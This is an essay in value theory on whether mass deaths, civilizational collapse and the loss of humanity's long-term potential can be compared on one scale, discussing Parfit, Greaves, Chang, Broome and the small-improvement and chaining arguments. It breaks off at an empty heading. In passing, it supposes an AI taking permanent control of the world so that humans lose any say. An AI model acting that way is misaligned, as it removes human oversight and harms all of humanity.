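# Whether mass death, civilizational collapse and the loss of humanity's future can be measured on one scale

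## The losses to be compared and what a single scale requires

Global catastrophic risks are possible events, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), that could do serious harm worldwide. People who study them want to know how bad each event would be, partly to decide which to guard against first. They commonly express everything an event would destroy in a single unit, such as lives, dollars or units of welfare, and add up the result. Whether this method makes sense is a question for value theory, the part of philosophy that asks what is good and how goods compare. A catastrophe can kill people, end a civilization and cut off a future that would otherwise have lasted for ages. Some philosophers doubt that a given amount of one of these losses must be worse than, less bad than or exactly as bad as a given amount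 of another.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) asked his readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. He took each outcome to be worse than the one before, and asked which of the two differences is greater. He believed most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the 99% war and the 100% war was very much greater.

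Parfit's answer rests on the future that survivors of the 99% war could have had. In a world of eight billion people, that war kills 7.92 billion and the 100% war kills only 80 million more, so his answer looks absurd if we count only deaths. But the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old, so those 80 million survivors might still have nearly all of human history ahead of them. Anyone who accepts his answer has to weigh billions of deaths against the loss of that future.

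### Deaths, collapse and lost potential

The 100% war combines three losses that other catastrophes can inflict separately. It kills the people now alive. It ends civilization, meaning the institutions, technology and stored knowledge that keep large societies running. Such a collapse may last a century or forever. It also takes away humanity's long-term potential, the good that humanity and its successors could still achieve.

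The word "potential" causes most of the difficulty. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, reviews how philosophers have tried to define an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that ruins humanity's whole future. Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Nick Bostrom's definition covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Both definitions deliberately include more than extinction. Greaves lists futures in which humanity survives but loses most of its prospects. A nuclear war or pandemic could reduce humanity to a much smaller population living at subsistence, with advanced civilization never returning. A totalitarian regime could use new technology to control the whole world permanently. Climate change could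 permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. If other intelligent and sentient beings took over from *Homo sapiens* and did well, that need not be a catastrophe, because the survival of the biological species is not what counts.

If humanity's potential means the best future that is still possible, almost nothing ever reduces it, because physics allows a minute chance of nearly anything, including a quantum fluctuation that puts an extinct humanity back together. Greaves gives a less exotic case, in which a dictatorship takes over the world and there is only around a 1% chance that anyone will ever overthrow it. The best possible future is as good as it was before, yet humanity's prospects have plainly collapsed. Potential could instead mean how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course. But this definition ignores the main reason a permanent dictatorship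 is a catastrophe, which is that humanity will not follow that course.

Greaves therefore turns to expected value. The expected value of a prospect is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of saving 500 lives, for example, has an expected value of five lives. Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently wipes out a large fraction of humanity's expected value. "Large" might mean 90% or 50%, and the fraction is measured against a baseline of immediate, painless extinction.

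Under that baseline, everyone now alive loses their remaining years and no later generations exist, so Greaves's total already combines deaths with lost potential. The definition also assumes that the value of a possible future can be expressed as a number. Greaves allows readers who reject expected value to substitute another measure of prospects, but they still need a measure. Because the dispute is about whether such a measure exists, it is safer to treat long-term potential as a good that humanity can have or lose, and to leave open whether a number can represent it.

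### Two test cases

Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is a poor test of whether the losses share a scale. The second war is at least as bad in every respect he describes, so one can rank it as worse without weighing one kind of loss against another. A harder comparison needs two outcomes that are each better than the other in some way.

In the *war outcome*, a war kills half of the eight billion people alive, and civilization later recovers. In the *loss outcome*, a catastrophe kills nobody, but humanity permanently loses its long-term potential, either because births stop or because AI takes permanent control.

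The loss outcome is the less familiar of the two and needs careful definition. If births cease, everyone now alive lives out a natural life, and the last person dies about a century later. If AI takes control, people may go on having children, but they no longer have any say in what becomes of the world, and the good that humanity might have achieved never comes about. Greaves points out that an AI takeover, even one that ends in human extinction, need not be a catastrophe if the AI then creates large numbers of beings whose lives go well. The loss outcome therefore has to be defined to exclude that possibility.

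The two versions of the loss of humanity's future may also need to be judged differently. Katie Steele, in Campbell and Torpman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2023), distinguishes threats that reduce the number of future lives from threats that lower their quality. Anyone who thinks extra lives are neither good nor bad in themselves will judge the absence of a generation quite differently from the misery of a generation under AI rule.

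| Catastrophe | Deaths of living people | Civilization | Long-term potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% war, then recovery | 7.92 billion | Collapses, later returns | Largely survives |
| Nuclear war or pandemic without recovery | Very many | Collapses for good | Largely gone |
| Permanent world dictatorship | Possibly few | Keeps its technology | Largely gone |
| War outcome | 4 billion | Recovers | Survives |
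| Loss outcome, births cease | None | Winds down with the last generation | Gone |
| Loss outcome, AI takes control | None | May keep running, outside human control | Gone |

### What a single scale has to do

People who put catastrophes on one scale may want anything from a ranking to a total that they can multiply by probabilities. The more they want the scale to do, the more they have to assume.

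A ranking is complete if any two options rank as better, worse or equally good. It is transitive if C is at least as good as A whenever C is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents the basic result that, for a finite set of options, one can assign numbers that match the ranking if and only if it is complete and transitive.

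Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks. There may be no answer to whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people reach the age of sixty. Some economists make completeness true almost by definition, since they treat a preference as nothing more than a disposition to choose, and anyone who has to choose will choose something. That does not help with catastrophes, where the question is whether the war outcome is better than the loss outcome. Somebody who had to pick between them could toss a coin, and the choice would not show which was better. Many decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, allow a person's preferences to have gaps, provided that she could fill them without breaking any other rule of rationality.

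Transitivity is harder to maintain when the relevant consideration changes from one comparison to the next. A buyer may prefer car B to car A for speed, car C to car B for safety, and car A to car C for looks. Parfit found a deeper case in population ethics, the Mere Addition Paradox. Everyone in world A is very well off. World A+ contains the same people at the same level, plus a separate group who are worse off but whose lives are worth living. World B has as many people as A+, all equally well off. They are worse off than the people in A, but the worse-off group in A+ would gain more from a change to B than the better-off group would lose. Parfit was inclined to believe that A+ is not worse than A, that B is better than A+, and that B is worse than A. By transitivity, the last two beliefs imply that A is better than A+, which contradicts the first.

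Parfit concluded that we must reject one of the three beliefs. Larry Temkin has argued that transitivity can fail when different features matter in different comparisons. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better than" means. Cyclic preferences also raise a practical worry. Someone who will swap A for B and B for C, and then pay to swap C for A, ends up with A again and less money, and the cycle can repeat.

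Even a complete ranking cannot show which of Parfit's two steps is larger. The numbers 0, −1 and −2 rank peace, the 99% war and the 100% war correctly, but so do 0, −1 and −1,000,000. Comparing the steps requires a common unit and an exchange rate, meaning how much of one loss counts the same as a unit of another. People do propose such figures. In 2004 Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction, "very conservatively", at $600 trillion. Rendall, who cites Posner, also cites an estimate that the 100% war would be something like a million times worse than the 99% war. If one death is the unit, the 100% war would then count the same as nearly eight quadrillion deaths.

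A fixed exchange rate requires more than completeness and transitivity. For any given loss of potential, some number of deaths must be equally bad, which rules out the view that no number of deaths could be. The rate must also stay the same however large the losses already are. If setting civilization back a century is as bad as ten million deaths when nobody has yet died, it must be as bad as ten million more deaths when four billion people have already died.

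Calculations about catastrophic risk normally use the most ambitious kind of scale, which yields totals that can be multiplied by probabilities. Suppose one programme lowers the probability of the war outcome by one in a thousand, and a rival programme lowers the probability of the loss outcome by one in a million. The first programme prevents four million deaths in expectation. The second does as much good only if the loss outcome counts as four trillion deaths, or a thousand war outcomes.

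Numbers that record only an order are useless for this purpose, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. An even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 has an average of 3, while an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. But if the numbers only rank the outcomes, the 5 could just as well be a 10, which would raise the second average to 5 and reverse the comparison.

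In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to obtain suitable numbers from a ranking of gambles. Suppose for now that peace is better than the war outcome and that the war outcome is better than the loss outcome. Let peace have the value 1 and the loss outcome the value 0. If a gamble with a 75% chance of peace and a 25% chance of the loss outcome is exactly as good as the war outcome for certain, the war outcome has the value 0.75. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the fixed points of a thermometer, but once it is made, the ranking of gambles determines the other values.

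Their theorem needs completeness and transitivity to hold for gambles as well as for sure outcomes. It also needs independence, which means that adding the same possibility at the same probability to two gambles does not change their order. Finally, it needs continuity, which means that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble with A and C as its possible outcomes is exactly as good as B. Many people would deny continuity by saying that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for ten dollars, yet the same people will cross a road, at some risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Someone who holds that even the slightest chance of losing humanity's future is worse than the certain deaths of four billion people also denies continuity, and no number between 0 and 1 can represent where she ranks the war outcome. The procedure also assumes that the outcomes can be ranked, so someone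 who finds that the war outcome and the loss outcome do not rank at all cannot use it.

### Terms for comparisons that fail

Philosophers use several words inconsistently to describe things that are hard or impossible to compare. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, complains that "incommensurable" has come to cover "a jumble of loosely related ideas".

Two outcomes are *unranked* when neither is better and they are not equally good, whatever the reason. They are *incomparable* when they are unranked because no positive relation of value holds between them. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) explains a positive relation as one that describes how two things stand to each other, as "better than" does and "not better than" does not. Most writers have assumed that "better than", "worse than" and "equally good" are the only positive relations. Chang proposes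 a fourth, being *on a par*, so that two outcomes could be unranked and still comparable.

Any such comparison has to be made in some respect. For the war outcome and the loss outcome, that respect is how good the world is overall, from an impartial point of view. The war outcome is worse for people now alive, and the loss outcome is worse in terms of the length of human history, but neither fact settles which is worse overall.

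*Incommensurable* means lacking a common unit of measurement. The idea goes back to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal. The diagonal is still longer than the side, and values can also be comparable without a common unit. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, considers someone who could spend a bonus on a new car or give it to Oxfam. There may be no unit that measures both options, yet the gift may still be morally better. Chang adds that incommensurable values undermine expected utility theory and cost-benefit analysis, because both presuppose a numerical measure. But a measure can sometimes be constructed without a ready-made unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern construct one from ranked gambles, so their method still requires a ranking.

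Other authors use the word differently. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies it to every pair that is unranked in the sense given above. An older edition of the entry used "incommensurable" for abstract values and "incomparable" for the concrete things that bear them. Joseph Raz treats the two words as synonyms. James Griffin extends "incommensurable" to cases in which one value trumps another, meaning that any amount of the first, however small, is worth more than any amount of the second.

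Griffin's trumping is better known as *lexical priority*, after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. Someone who gives humanity's long-term potential lexical priority over the lives of people now alive can easily rank the war outcome above the loss outcome. Her ranking is complete, even though it gives no exchange rate between that potential and those lives.

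## The small-improvement argument and four explanations of it

Some people who compare the war outcome with the loss outcome cannot say that either is worse. They might conclude that the two are equally bad. That would support a single scale, on which losing humanity's long-term potential would count the same as four billion deaths. The small-improvement argument is meant to block the conclusion that the outcomes are equally bad. Ronald de Sousa introduced it in 1974, and Joseph Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong later took it up.

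In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang applies the argument to a career in corporate law and one in philosophy, described to make it as plausible as possible that neither is better.

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical career.
2. The same legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is not better than the philosophical career.
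4. So the two original careers are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good things must also be better than the other. If the two careers were equally good, an extra $1,000 would make one better than the other. It doesn't, so the careers are not equally good, and they are unranked.

The argument about catastrophes has the same form.

1. The war outcome is neither better nor worse than the loss outcome.
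2. A war that kills 1,000 fewer people, and is otherwise the same, is better than the war outcome.
3. That slightly smaller war is not better than the loss outcome.
4. So the war outcome and the loss outcome are not equally bad.

Hardly anyone will deny that 1,000 fewer deaths is an improvement. Someone who cannot decide whether four billion deaths or the end of humanity's prospects is worse will not find the choice easier on hearing that the toll is really 3,999,999,000. People will dispute the premise that neither catastrophe is worse. Anyone who gives humanity's future lexical priority rejects it, and so does anyone who thinks nothing could be worse than killing half the people alive. The argument matters to those who have thought about both catastrophes and find neither worse, because it means they cannot call the two equally bad.

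### Changing the number of lives saved

The improvement can be larger or smaller than 1,000 lives. We can imagine a chain of wars that differ only in how many people they kill, from ten to nearly everyone, with civilization recovering after each. We can then compare every war in the chain with the same loss outcome. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, calls this a standard configuration, meaning a chain of things that are ranked against each other and one fixed thing outside the chain to compare them with. Increasing the improvement to the war outcome shows how much of the chain is unranked against the loss outcome.

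| Lives saved | Deaths that remain | What follows if the smaller war is still not better than the loss outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,999,999,000 | The two were not equally bad, but the unranked zone could be tiny |
| 1 million | 3.999 billion | The zone is at least a million deaths wide |
| 3 billion | 1 billion | The zone stretches at least from one billion deaths to four billion |

If the zone is narrow, with the loss outcome counting as somewhere between 3.9 and 4.1 billion deaths, most of a planner's calculations come out the same whichever figure she uses. But a zone from one billion to four billion leaves the exchange rate unsettled by a factor of at least four, and many calculations will depend on which end she picks.

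The zone may have no upper edge. The row has to stop at eight billion deaths, because that is everyone alive, and some people will think that even a war that kills 7.9 billion is no worse than losing the whole future, provided that civilization recovers.

Bigger improvements also change how convincing the argument is. When the difference is only 1,000 lives, a critic can say that the person judging has failed to notice a slight change in the balance. That objection fails when the difference is three billion lives, but fewer people accept the premise the argument then needs, because many will say that a war that kills one billion is plainly less bad than the loss outcome. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* first challenges the small-improvement argument, then explores "huge-improvement" versions as seemingly more promising.

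### Ignorance of a true ranking

Perhaps one catastrophe is worse, or the two are exactly equally bad, but nobody can tell which. Donald Regan raised this objection against Raz in 1989. Very different things are hard to compare, so someone who says "neither is worse" may only be justified in saying "I don't know".

Chang first answers with a case about your own taste, where there seems to be no room for ignorance. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. Jeff McMahan suggested that the memory of the coffee might fade before you get to the tea, as had happened to him with whiskies. Chang therefore offers another example, two dresses you can see side by side.

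Nobody has this kind of authority over which catastrophe is worse, but another of Chang's examples is closer to that question. A philosophy department has to decide whether Aye or Bea has shown more talent in her published work. The committee reads everything, consults experts around the world, argues at length and concludes that neither has shown more. Chang says the members then have positive evidence that neither is better, not just a lack of evidence that one is. Anyone who thinks they are wrong should explain why careful people make this mistake so regularly.

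Comparing the two catastrophes is only partly like the committee's comparison. We are told the war's death toll but not how good the lost future would have been. A hesitant person who learned that it would have been a billion years of flourishing, or ten thousand years of drudgery, might rank the catastrophes immediately. So some of the hesitation comes from not knowing the facts. To find out whether any would remain, we would have to imagine that future fully described and ask again.

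Chang also gives an abstract version that does not rely on anyone's judgment about a particular pair. Suppose that some wars in the row are better than the loss outcome and others are worse, and that a difference of 1,000 deaths is never enough to separate a better war from a worse one. Then some war between them is neither better nor worse than the loss outcome. If that war were exactly as bad as the loss outcome, 500 fewer deaths would make it better and 500 more would make it worse. But those two wars would differ by 1,000 deaths, which contradicts the second supposition. So the war in between is unranked. This version works only if some war in the row is worse than the loss outcome, and people who care most about the future will deny that any is.

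A defender of the hidden ranking can reply that small differences do sometimes reverse the order, but must then accept that at some exact death toll, one more death makes the war worse than the loss outcome. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang finds such precision hard to believe even for careers and salaries. But the boundary may still exist, and some philosophers think denying completeness is worse. *The Case for Comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2020) defends a general principle about comparative words that, applied to "good", amounts to completeness. It argues that the principle is needed to explain why several patterns of inference seem obviously valid, and that exceptions to it would have absurd consequences.

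One set of arguments by Dorr and his colleagues starts from Strong Monotonicity, the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, respond to those arguments and defend the possibility that some things are incomparable. Even if Dorr and his colleagues are right that the ranking is complete, ignorance need not be the explanation, because a complete ranking could also be vague.

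### Vagueness and the collapsing principle

A vague word has borderline cases. No particular number of hairs separates people who are bald from people who are not, and no one could find one by doing more research. Broome thinks that "better than" is vague in a similar way, often because it is indeterminate how several factors weigh against each other. For example, he thinks it is indeterminate whether Salisbury Cathedral is more impressive than Stonehenge.

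He describes two possibilities for the wars in the middle of the row. Under what he calls hard indeterminacy, it is false that they are better than the loss outcome and also false that they are worse. Under what he calls soft indeterminacy, which is vagueness, neither claim is true or false.

Many people would like to combine the two by saying that both claims are false in the middle of the zone and that the zone has blurred edges. Broome rules this out with his collapsing principle: if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. He defends it with an example from Canberra, where each new suburb goes to the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. Suppose a judge finds it false that Wye was greater than Exe, but not false that Exe was greater than Wye. Exe should then get the suburb without a coin toss, and Broome thinks this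 could not be so clear unless Exe was the greater Australian.

At the lower edge of the zone, unranked wars give way to wars that are less bad than the loss outcome. If that edge is blurred, then for a borderline war it is false that the loss outcome is better than the war, but not false that the war is better than the loss outcome. The collapsing principle then implies that the war is better, so it was not a borderline case. A hard zone must therefore have sharp edges, each at an exact death toll. Broome does not believe in a boundary that nobody could detect, so he concludes that the whole zone is vague.

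Broome uses a theory of vagueness called supervaluationism. It holds that a vague term can be made precise in several acceptable ways, and that a sentence containing the term is true only if it is true on all of them. Here each way of making "better" precise could be an exchange rate. Suppose that any rate is acceptable if it counts the loss outcome as between one billion and six billion deaths. A war that kills ten people is better than the loss outcome, because it is better at every rate. The war outcome, with its four billion deaths, is worse than the loss outcome at the lowest rate and better at the highest, so it is neither true that it is worse nor true that it is better. But at every rate it is better, worse or equally bad, so it is true that one of the three relations holds, though there is no fact about which. The ranking is complete in this thin sense, but it still does not provide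 an exchange rate.

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome later accepted a counterexample to the collapsing principle by Luke Elson. When Elson plans a holiday, he prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and size makes no other difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. It is false that Ireland is a better destination than France, but it is not false that France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better, which requires France to be definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction.

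Broome replies that Elson's preference is contrived and that he doesn't know of a more natural property with the same all-or-nothing structure. He thinks the principle may still hold in ordinary cases. Erik Carlson, and later Henrik Andersson and Anders Herlitz, proposed a weaker version, which concludes only that A is at least as good as B. Elson's example doesn't refute this version, which still rules out a hard zone, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009), doubts that vagueness rules out other kinds of unranked pairs. In *Incommensurability as vagueness*, Elson argues, without using the collapsing principle, that vagueness can explain most of what is puzzling about unranked options.

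Broome now puts more weight on the fact that comparisons seem to come in degrees. As the death toll falls from four billion to two billion, the case for calling the war less bad than the loss outcome grows stronger, even if it never becomes conclusive. Vagueness explains this well, because as the toll falls, the war is less bad on more of the acceptable exchange rates. In a hard zone, the claim that the war is less bad is just as false at two billion deaths as at four billion. Broome admits that a defender of hard zones could explain the degrees another way, but only with more assumptions.

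Chang's main objection to the vagueness explanation is that a decree can settle a borderline case but not a hard comparison. Suppose Jack has to put Herbert, who is borderline bald, into a pile marked "bald" or one marked "not bald". He may as well toss a coin, and if Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, she and Jack have no real disagreement. But if Jack says that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo and Jill denies it, they still have something to argue about. Chang calls the question that stays open after a decree "resolutional remainder", and takes it as a sign that the case is not one of vagueness.

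Catastrophes seem to fit Chang's description. If a ministry announced that the loss of humanity's future counts as two billion deaths, that would not settle which catastrophe is worse, and an official who favored six billion could keep arguing for that figure. Some defenders of vagueness attribute this to the anxiety people feel when the stakes are high. Chang replies that when a teacher arbitrarily declares Timmy's finger painting more beautiful than Tommy's, nobody is anxious, yet the declaration does not settle which painting is more beautiful. Defenders can also say that moral words are vague in their own way, with borderline cases that stay open to argument. Chang allows for this but says they would then need a new account of what vagueness is. Her objection is a good reason not to treat an exchange rate as a convention that officials can simply adopt, but a much weaker reason to think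 that only one rate is defensible.

### How far incomparability can extend

Raz instead concludes from the small-improvement argument that the unranked options are incomparable. The argument alone cannot establish this because, as Nicolas Espinoza points out in *The small improvement argument* (2008), it does not distinguish incomparability from the indeterminacy that vague comparatives can produce.

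Deaths and the loss of humanity's future are very different things, but some amounts of one can be compared with some amounts of the other. A war that kills ten people is terrible, but it is plainly less bad than permanently losing everything that humanity could have become. Someone who sees nothing bad in an end to births may say that the ten deaths are worse, but she is also comparing the two. Chang makes the general point that a very poor example of one kind of value can almost always be compared with a superb example of another.

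The only way to resist is to hold, as some people do, the very strict view that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The ten victims are worse off in the war, so on this view the war cannot be better than the loss outcome. Broome replies with an example in which a piece of good fortune could go to either of two people. One has already had all the luck she could want and would hardly benefit, while the other would escape grinding poverty. Anyone who thinks that outcomes can be good or bad at all has to admit that it would be better if the poor person got it, so one person's good can sometimes outweigh another's. But both people exist whoever gets the good fortune, so the example does not show how to weigh a death against a life that never begins.

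The example of ten deaths does not affect the more modest claim that only the middle of the row is incomparable with the loss outcome. Someone can consistently say that a war killing ten people, or ten thousand, is less bad than the loss outcome, and that a war killing two billion is incomparable with it.

Even this modest claim requires the two losses to differ in kind. Chang notes that if goodness depends only on how many lives are saved, any two outcomes can be ranked, because any two numbers can. This is why the wars can be ranked against each other. If the loss outcome were bad only because of the number of missing lives, each counting the same as a death, it could be ranked against every war too.

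### Parity and the chaining argument

Chang agrees that the small-improvement argument reveals unranked pairs, but argues that at least some of them are on a par rather than incomparable. Her chaining argument uses Mozart and Michelangelo again and adds a very bad imaginary sculptor called Talentlessi. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) sets out the argument in numbered steps, which are roughly as follows.

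1. Mozart and Michelangelo are unranked in creativity.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is far more creative.
3. A series of possible sculptors leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and each differs from the one before by a small change in a single respect.
4. If two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable.
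5. So Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.
6. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable but unranked, which leaves only parity.

The same reasoning applies to the row of wars. The war that kills ten people is comparable with the loss outcome, and adding ten deaths 399,999,999 times brings the toll to four billion. If ten more deaths can never make a comparable pair incomparable, the war outcome is comparable with the loss outcome. By the small-improvement argument the two are also unranked, so they are on a par.

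The small-improvement argument depends on the principle that small changes cannot destroy comparability, and Chang accepts that this principle has exceptions. Economists of the 1930s commonly held that nobody can compare one person's welfare with another's. On their view, if you have 10 units of welfare and I have 9 in one state, and you have 9 and I have 10 in another, the two states are incomparable. But if your welfare in the second state rises from 9 to 10, that state becomes better than the first, so a change of one unit determines whether the two are comparable. Chang therefore limits the principle to cases in which the relevant considerations can be weighed against each other.

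The principle also fails if a series of small changes brings in a new kind of value. Enough small pay rises may lift a lawyer into the upper class, which matters in a different way from the money. The same could happen in the series of wars, because a large enough death toll may destroy the institutions on which civilization depends. Chang suggests constructing the series so that its earlier members also have the new feature, but to a lesser degree. Here, we would suppose that even the smallest war sets civilization back a little.

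Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, objects that a comparison can be easy at the start of a series for a reason that no longer applies at the end. If one career pays a few cents more than another but has much worse working conditions, it is the worse career. This is clear without weighing pay against conditions, because a few cents can be ignored. When the difference in pay is large, the two must be weighed, and the easy comparison does not show that they can be. The objection is less convincing for catastrophes, because ten deaths are too important to ignore. Someone who judges the ten-death war less bad than the loss outcome has already weighed those deaths against humanity's future and found that the future matters more.

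Elson's more damaging charge is that the chaining argument may be a sorites, a fallacy that exploits a vague word. An example is the argument that a person with £1 is not rich, and an extra £1 never makes anyone rich, so a person with a million pounds is not rich. Chang had anticipated the charge and argued that unranked pairs are not borderline cases of "better", "worse" or "equally good". Elson replies that "incomparable" may be the vague word. Wars in the middle of the row may be definitely incomparable with the loss outcome, while it is vague where incomparability begins. No single addition of ten deaths would then seem to change whether a war is comparable with the loss outcome, just as no single pound seems to make anyone rich, so Chang's principle would look true even if it were false.

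If the edge is sharp, some addition of ten deaths makes a comparable pair incomparable, and the principle is false. Anyone who assumes the principle has therefore already ruled out a sharp edge. Elson does not claim to have disproved parity, or even to have proved that the argument is a sorites. Proving the latter would require already knowing that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable, the way everyone knows a millionaire is rich.

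Broome's collapsing principle rules out a hard zone with vague boundaries. Elson can appeal to such a zone only because he rejects the principle, and his holiday example gives him a reason to reject it.

Chang answers that two things are comparable when one is better, they are equally good, or they are on a par. So "comparable" can be vague only if at least one of those relations is vague, and she thinks Elson denies this. But Elson describes sculptors on the border between being worse than Mozart and being incomparable with him, so "worse than Mozart" is vague there too. He seems able to accept her point and keep his objection.

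In *Parity and Comparability* (2016), Andersson raises the related worry that Chang's principle may assume what it is supposed to prove. He adds that it leaves very little room for incomparability, because any difference between two things can be broken down into small differences in single respects. Chang replies that she never meant the principle to apply everywhere, that incomparable things also differ in these small ways, and that readers should consider cases such as Mozart and Michelangelo for themselves. Her argument then depends on an intuition about a few examples, and Elson has already offered another explanation of that intuition. The ten-death war is securely comparable with the loss outcome, but the chain gives little reason to think that the war outcome is too.

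Joshua Gert proposed describing parity with ranges of numbers instead of single values. On his proposal, one thing is better than another only if the lowest value in its range is above the highest value in the other's. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, rejects the proposal because it violates basic axioms of comparability. Suppose the loss outcome counts as anything from one billion to six billion deaths. In a second loss outcome, births stop ten years later and those ten years go well. The second is slightly less bad, but its range would overlap almost entirely with the first's, so it would not count as better under Gert's rule.

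### The consequences for someone who has to choose

Suppose that a government can prevent either the war outcome or the loss outcome, but not both, and wants to prevent whichever is worse.

If it merely does not know which is worse, there is a fact to discover, and more research may help. Until then, it can treat the exchange rate like any other unknown quantity. If it thinks the loss outcome is equally likely to count as one billion deaths or nine billion, the average is five billion. That is more than the war would kill, so it has a reason to prevent the loss outcome.

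If "worse" is vague, there is no true rate, so the average of the acceptable rates does not estimate one. Broome thinks a choice between two such options may be neither definitely permissible nor definitely impermissible, and that permissibility comes in degrees. The fewer people the war would kill, the more the government should lean towards preventing the loss outcome instead of the war.

Raz thinks that if the catastrophes are incomparable, the government can use reason to exclude options that are not worth considering, and then choose among the rest by an act of will. Chang believes that no choice between incomparable options can be justified. Parity matters to her partly because she thinks that a choice between options on a par can be justified, and that a chooser can create a new reason by committing to one of them. Boot replies that parity and incomparability leave the chooser in the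 same position, because in both cases the reasons for one option do not outweigh the reasons for the other. Before any commitment, he seems to be right, because the government cannot defend preventing either catastrophe by saying that the other one was less bad.

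## Why a missing future life may not be comparable with a death

The small-improvement argument starts from the judgment that neither catastrophe is worse, but gives no reason for that judgment. One possible reason is that the catastrophes differ in who bears the loss. The war kills four billion people, and each of them is worse off for dying. If births cease, the people who would have been born never exist, so it is hard to identify anyone who has lost those future lives.

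Theron Pummer, in *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, gives an example of a death and an example of a missing future life. Jane accidentally steps in front of a bus and dies, when she would otherwise have had another eighty good years. Lucy would also have had eighty good years if a particular couple had conceived her one night in June 2016, but they did not, and she never exists. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, measures the harm of dying as the difference between how good a person's whole life would have been if it had continued and how good it is if it ends now. This measure works for Jane but not for Lucy, because Lucy has no shorter life to compare with the longer one.

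### Whether existing can be better for a person

Comparativists hold that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. Non-comparativists deny this, often because of an argument by Broome. Suppose it is better for Lucy to live than never to have lived. Then it would have been worse for her if she had never lived. But in that case "there would have been no her for it to be worse for".

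Greaves and John Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing Existence and Non-Existence*, reply that the argument proves too much. It assumes that one world can be better for someone than another only if that person exists, and that such a comparison, if it can be true at all, would be true whichever of the two worlds came about. Suppose Connie does not exist but could have had a life at welfare 20 or at welfare 10. Both sides want to say that the life at 20 is better for her, but the first assumption rules this out because she does not exist. Greaves and Cusbert see no reason to accept the second assumption unless these comparisons hold either in every world or in none. But if they do, the life at 20 would not be better for Connie even in a world where she was living it. Nothing could then be better for anyone who might not have existed, which is absurd.

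They suggest that "better for Lucy" compares two lives, or two ways things could go for her, and that a comparison between lives can hold whether or not anybody lives them. They claim only that metaphysics leaves open whether existing is better for Lucy.

Rabinowicz (2020), in *Getting Personal*, makes a smaller concession to comparativism. He thinks it can be true that John's life is better for him than never existing, because John exists and so can stand in that relation. If John had never existed, that would not have been worse for him. On this view, how bad it is to lose humanity's future depends on whether the loss happens. If the future goes ahead, the people in it can truly say that existing is better for them, but if births cease, the loss is worse for none of the people who would have lived.

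Krister Bykvist thinks that even this goes too far, because something can be better for a person only if it would leave her better off, and nobody can be better off existing than not existing. But he rejects the principle that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, because of a case he describes in *Person-affecting and non-identity* (2020). He compares adding a huge number of very happy people to the world with adding a huge number of different people who are very unhappy. None of the added people exist in both worlds, so neither world is better for any of them, yet the happy world is clearly better. If he is right, the loss outcome might be worse than the war outcome even though it is worse for nobody.

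Pummer defends comparativism with a case on the border between dying and never existing. Suppose that being a person requires enough of some property that comes in fine degrees, perhaps a mental capacity. In one case, something has barely enough of it for one second before an accident destroys it. In a second case, the thing has slightly too little when the same accident destroys it. Without the accident, either would have gone on to have eighty good years, or a thousand. If never existing cannot be worse for anyone, the first accident deprives a person of all those years and the second deprives nobody of anything, although the two cases hardly differ. Pummer finds this implausible and concludes that never existing can be worse for someone.

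Pummer assumes that the harm of a death grows without limit as the number of good years lost increases. One can deny this for a being that was a person for only a second, since almost nothing would connect it to whoever lived those thousand years. The two accidents would then be almost equally bad, and the argument would not refute non-comparativism.

Even if non-comparativism is true, it does not make the catastrophes unranked. Someone who thinks only harms to people count will say the war is worse, because it harms four billion people and the end of births harms no one. The conclusion that the two are unranked also requires a claim about how extra lives affect the value of the world.

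### The intuition of neutrality

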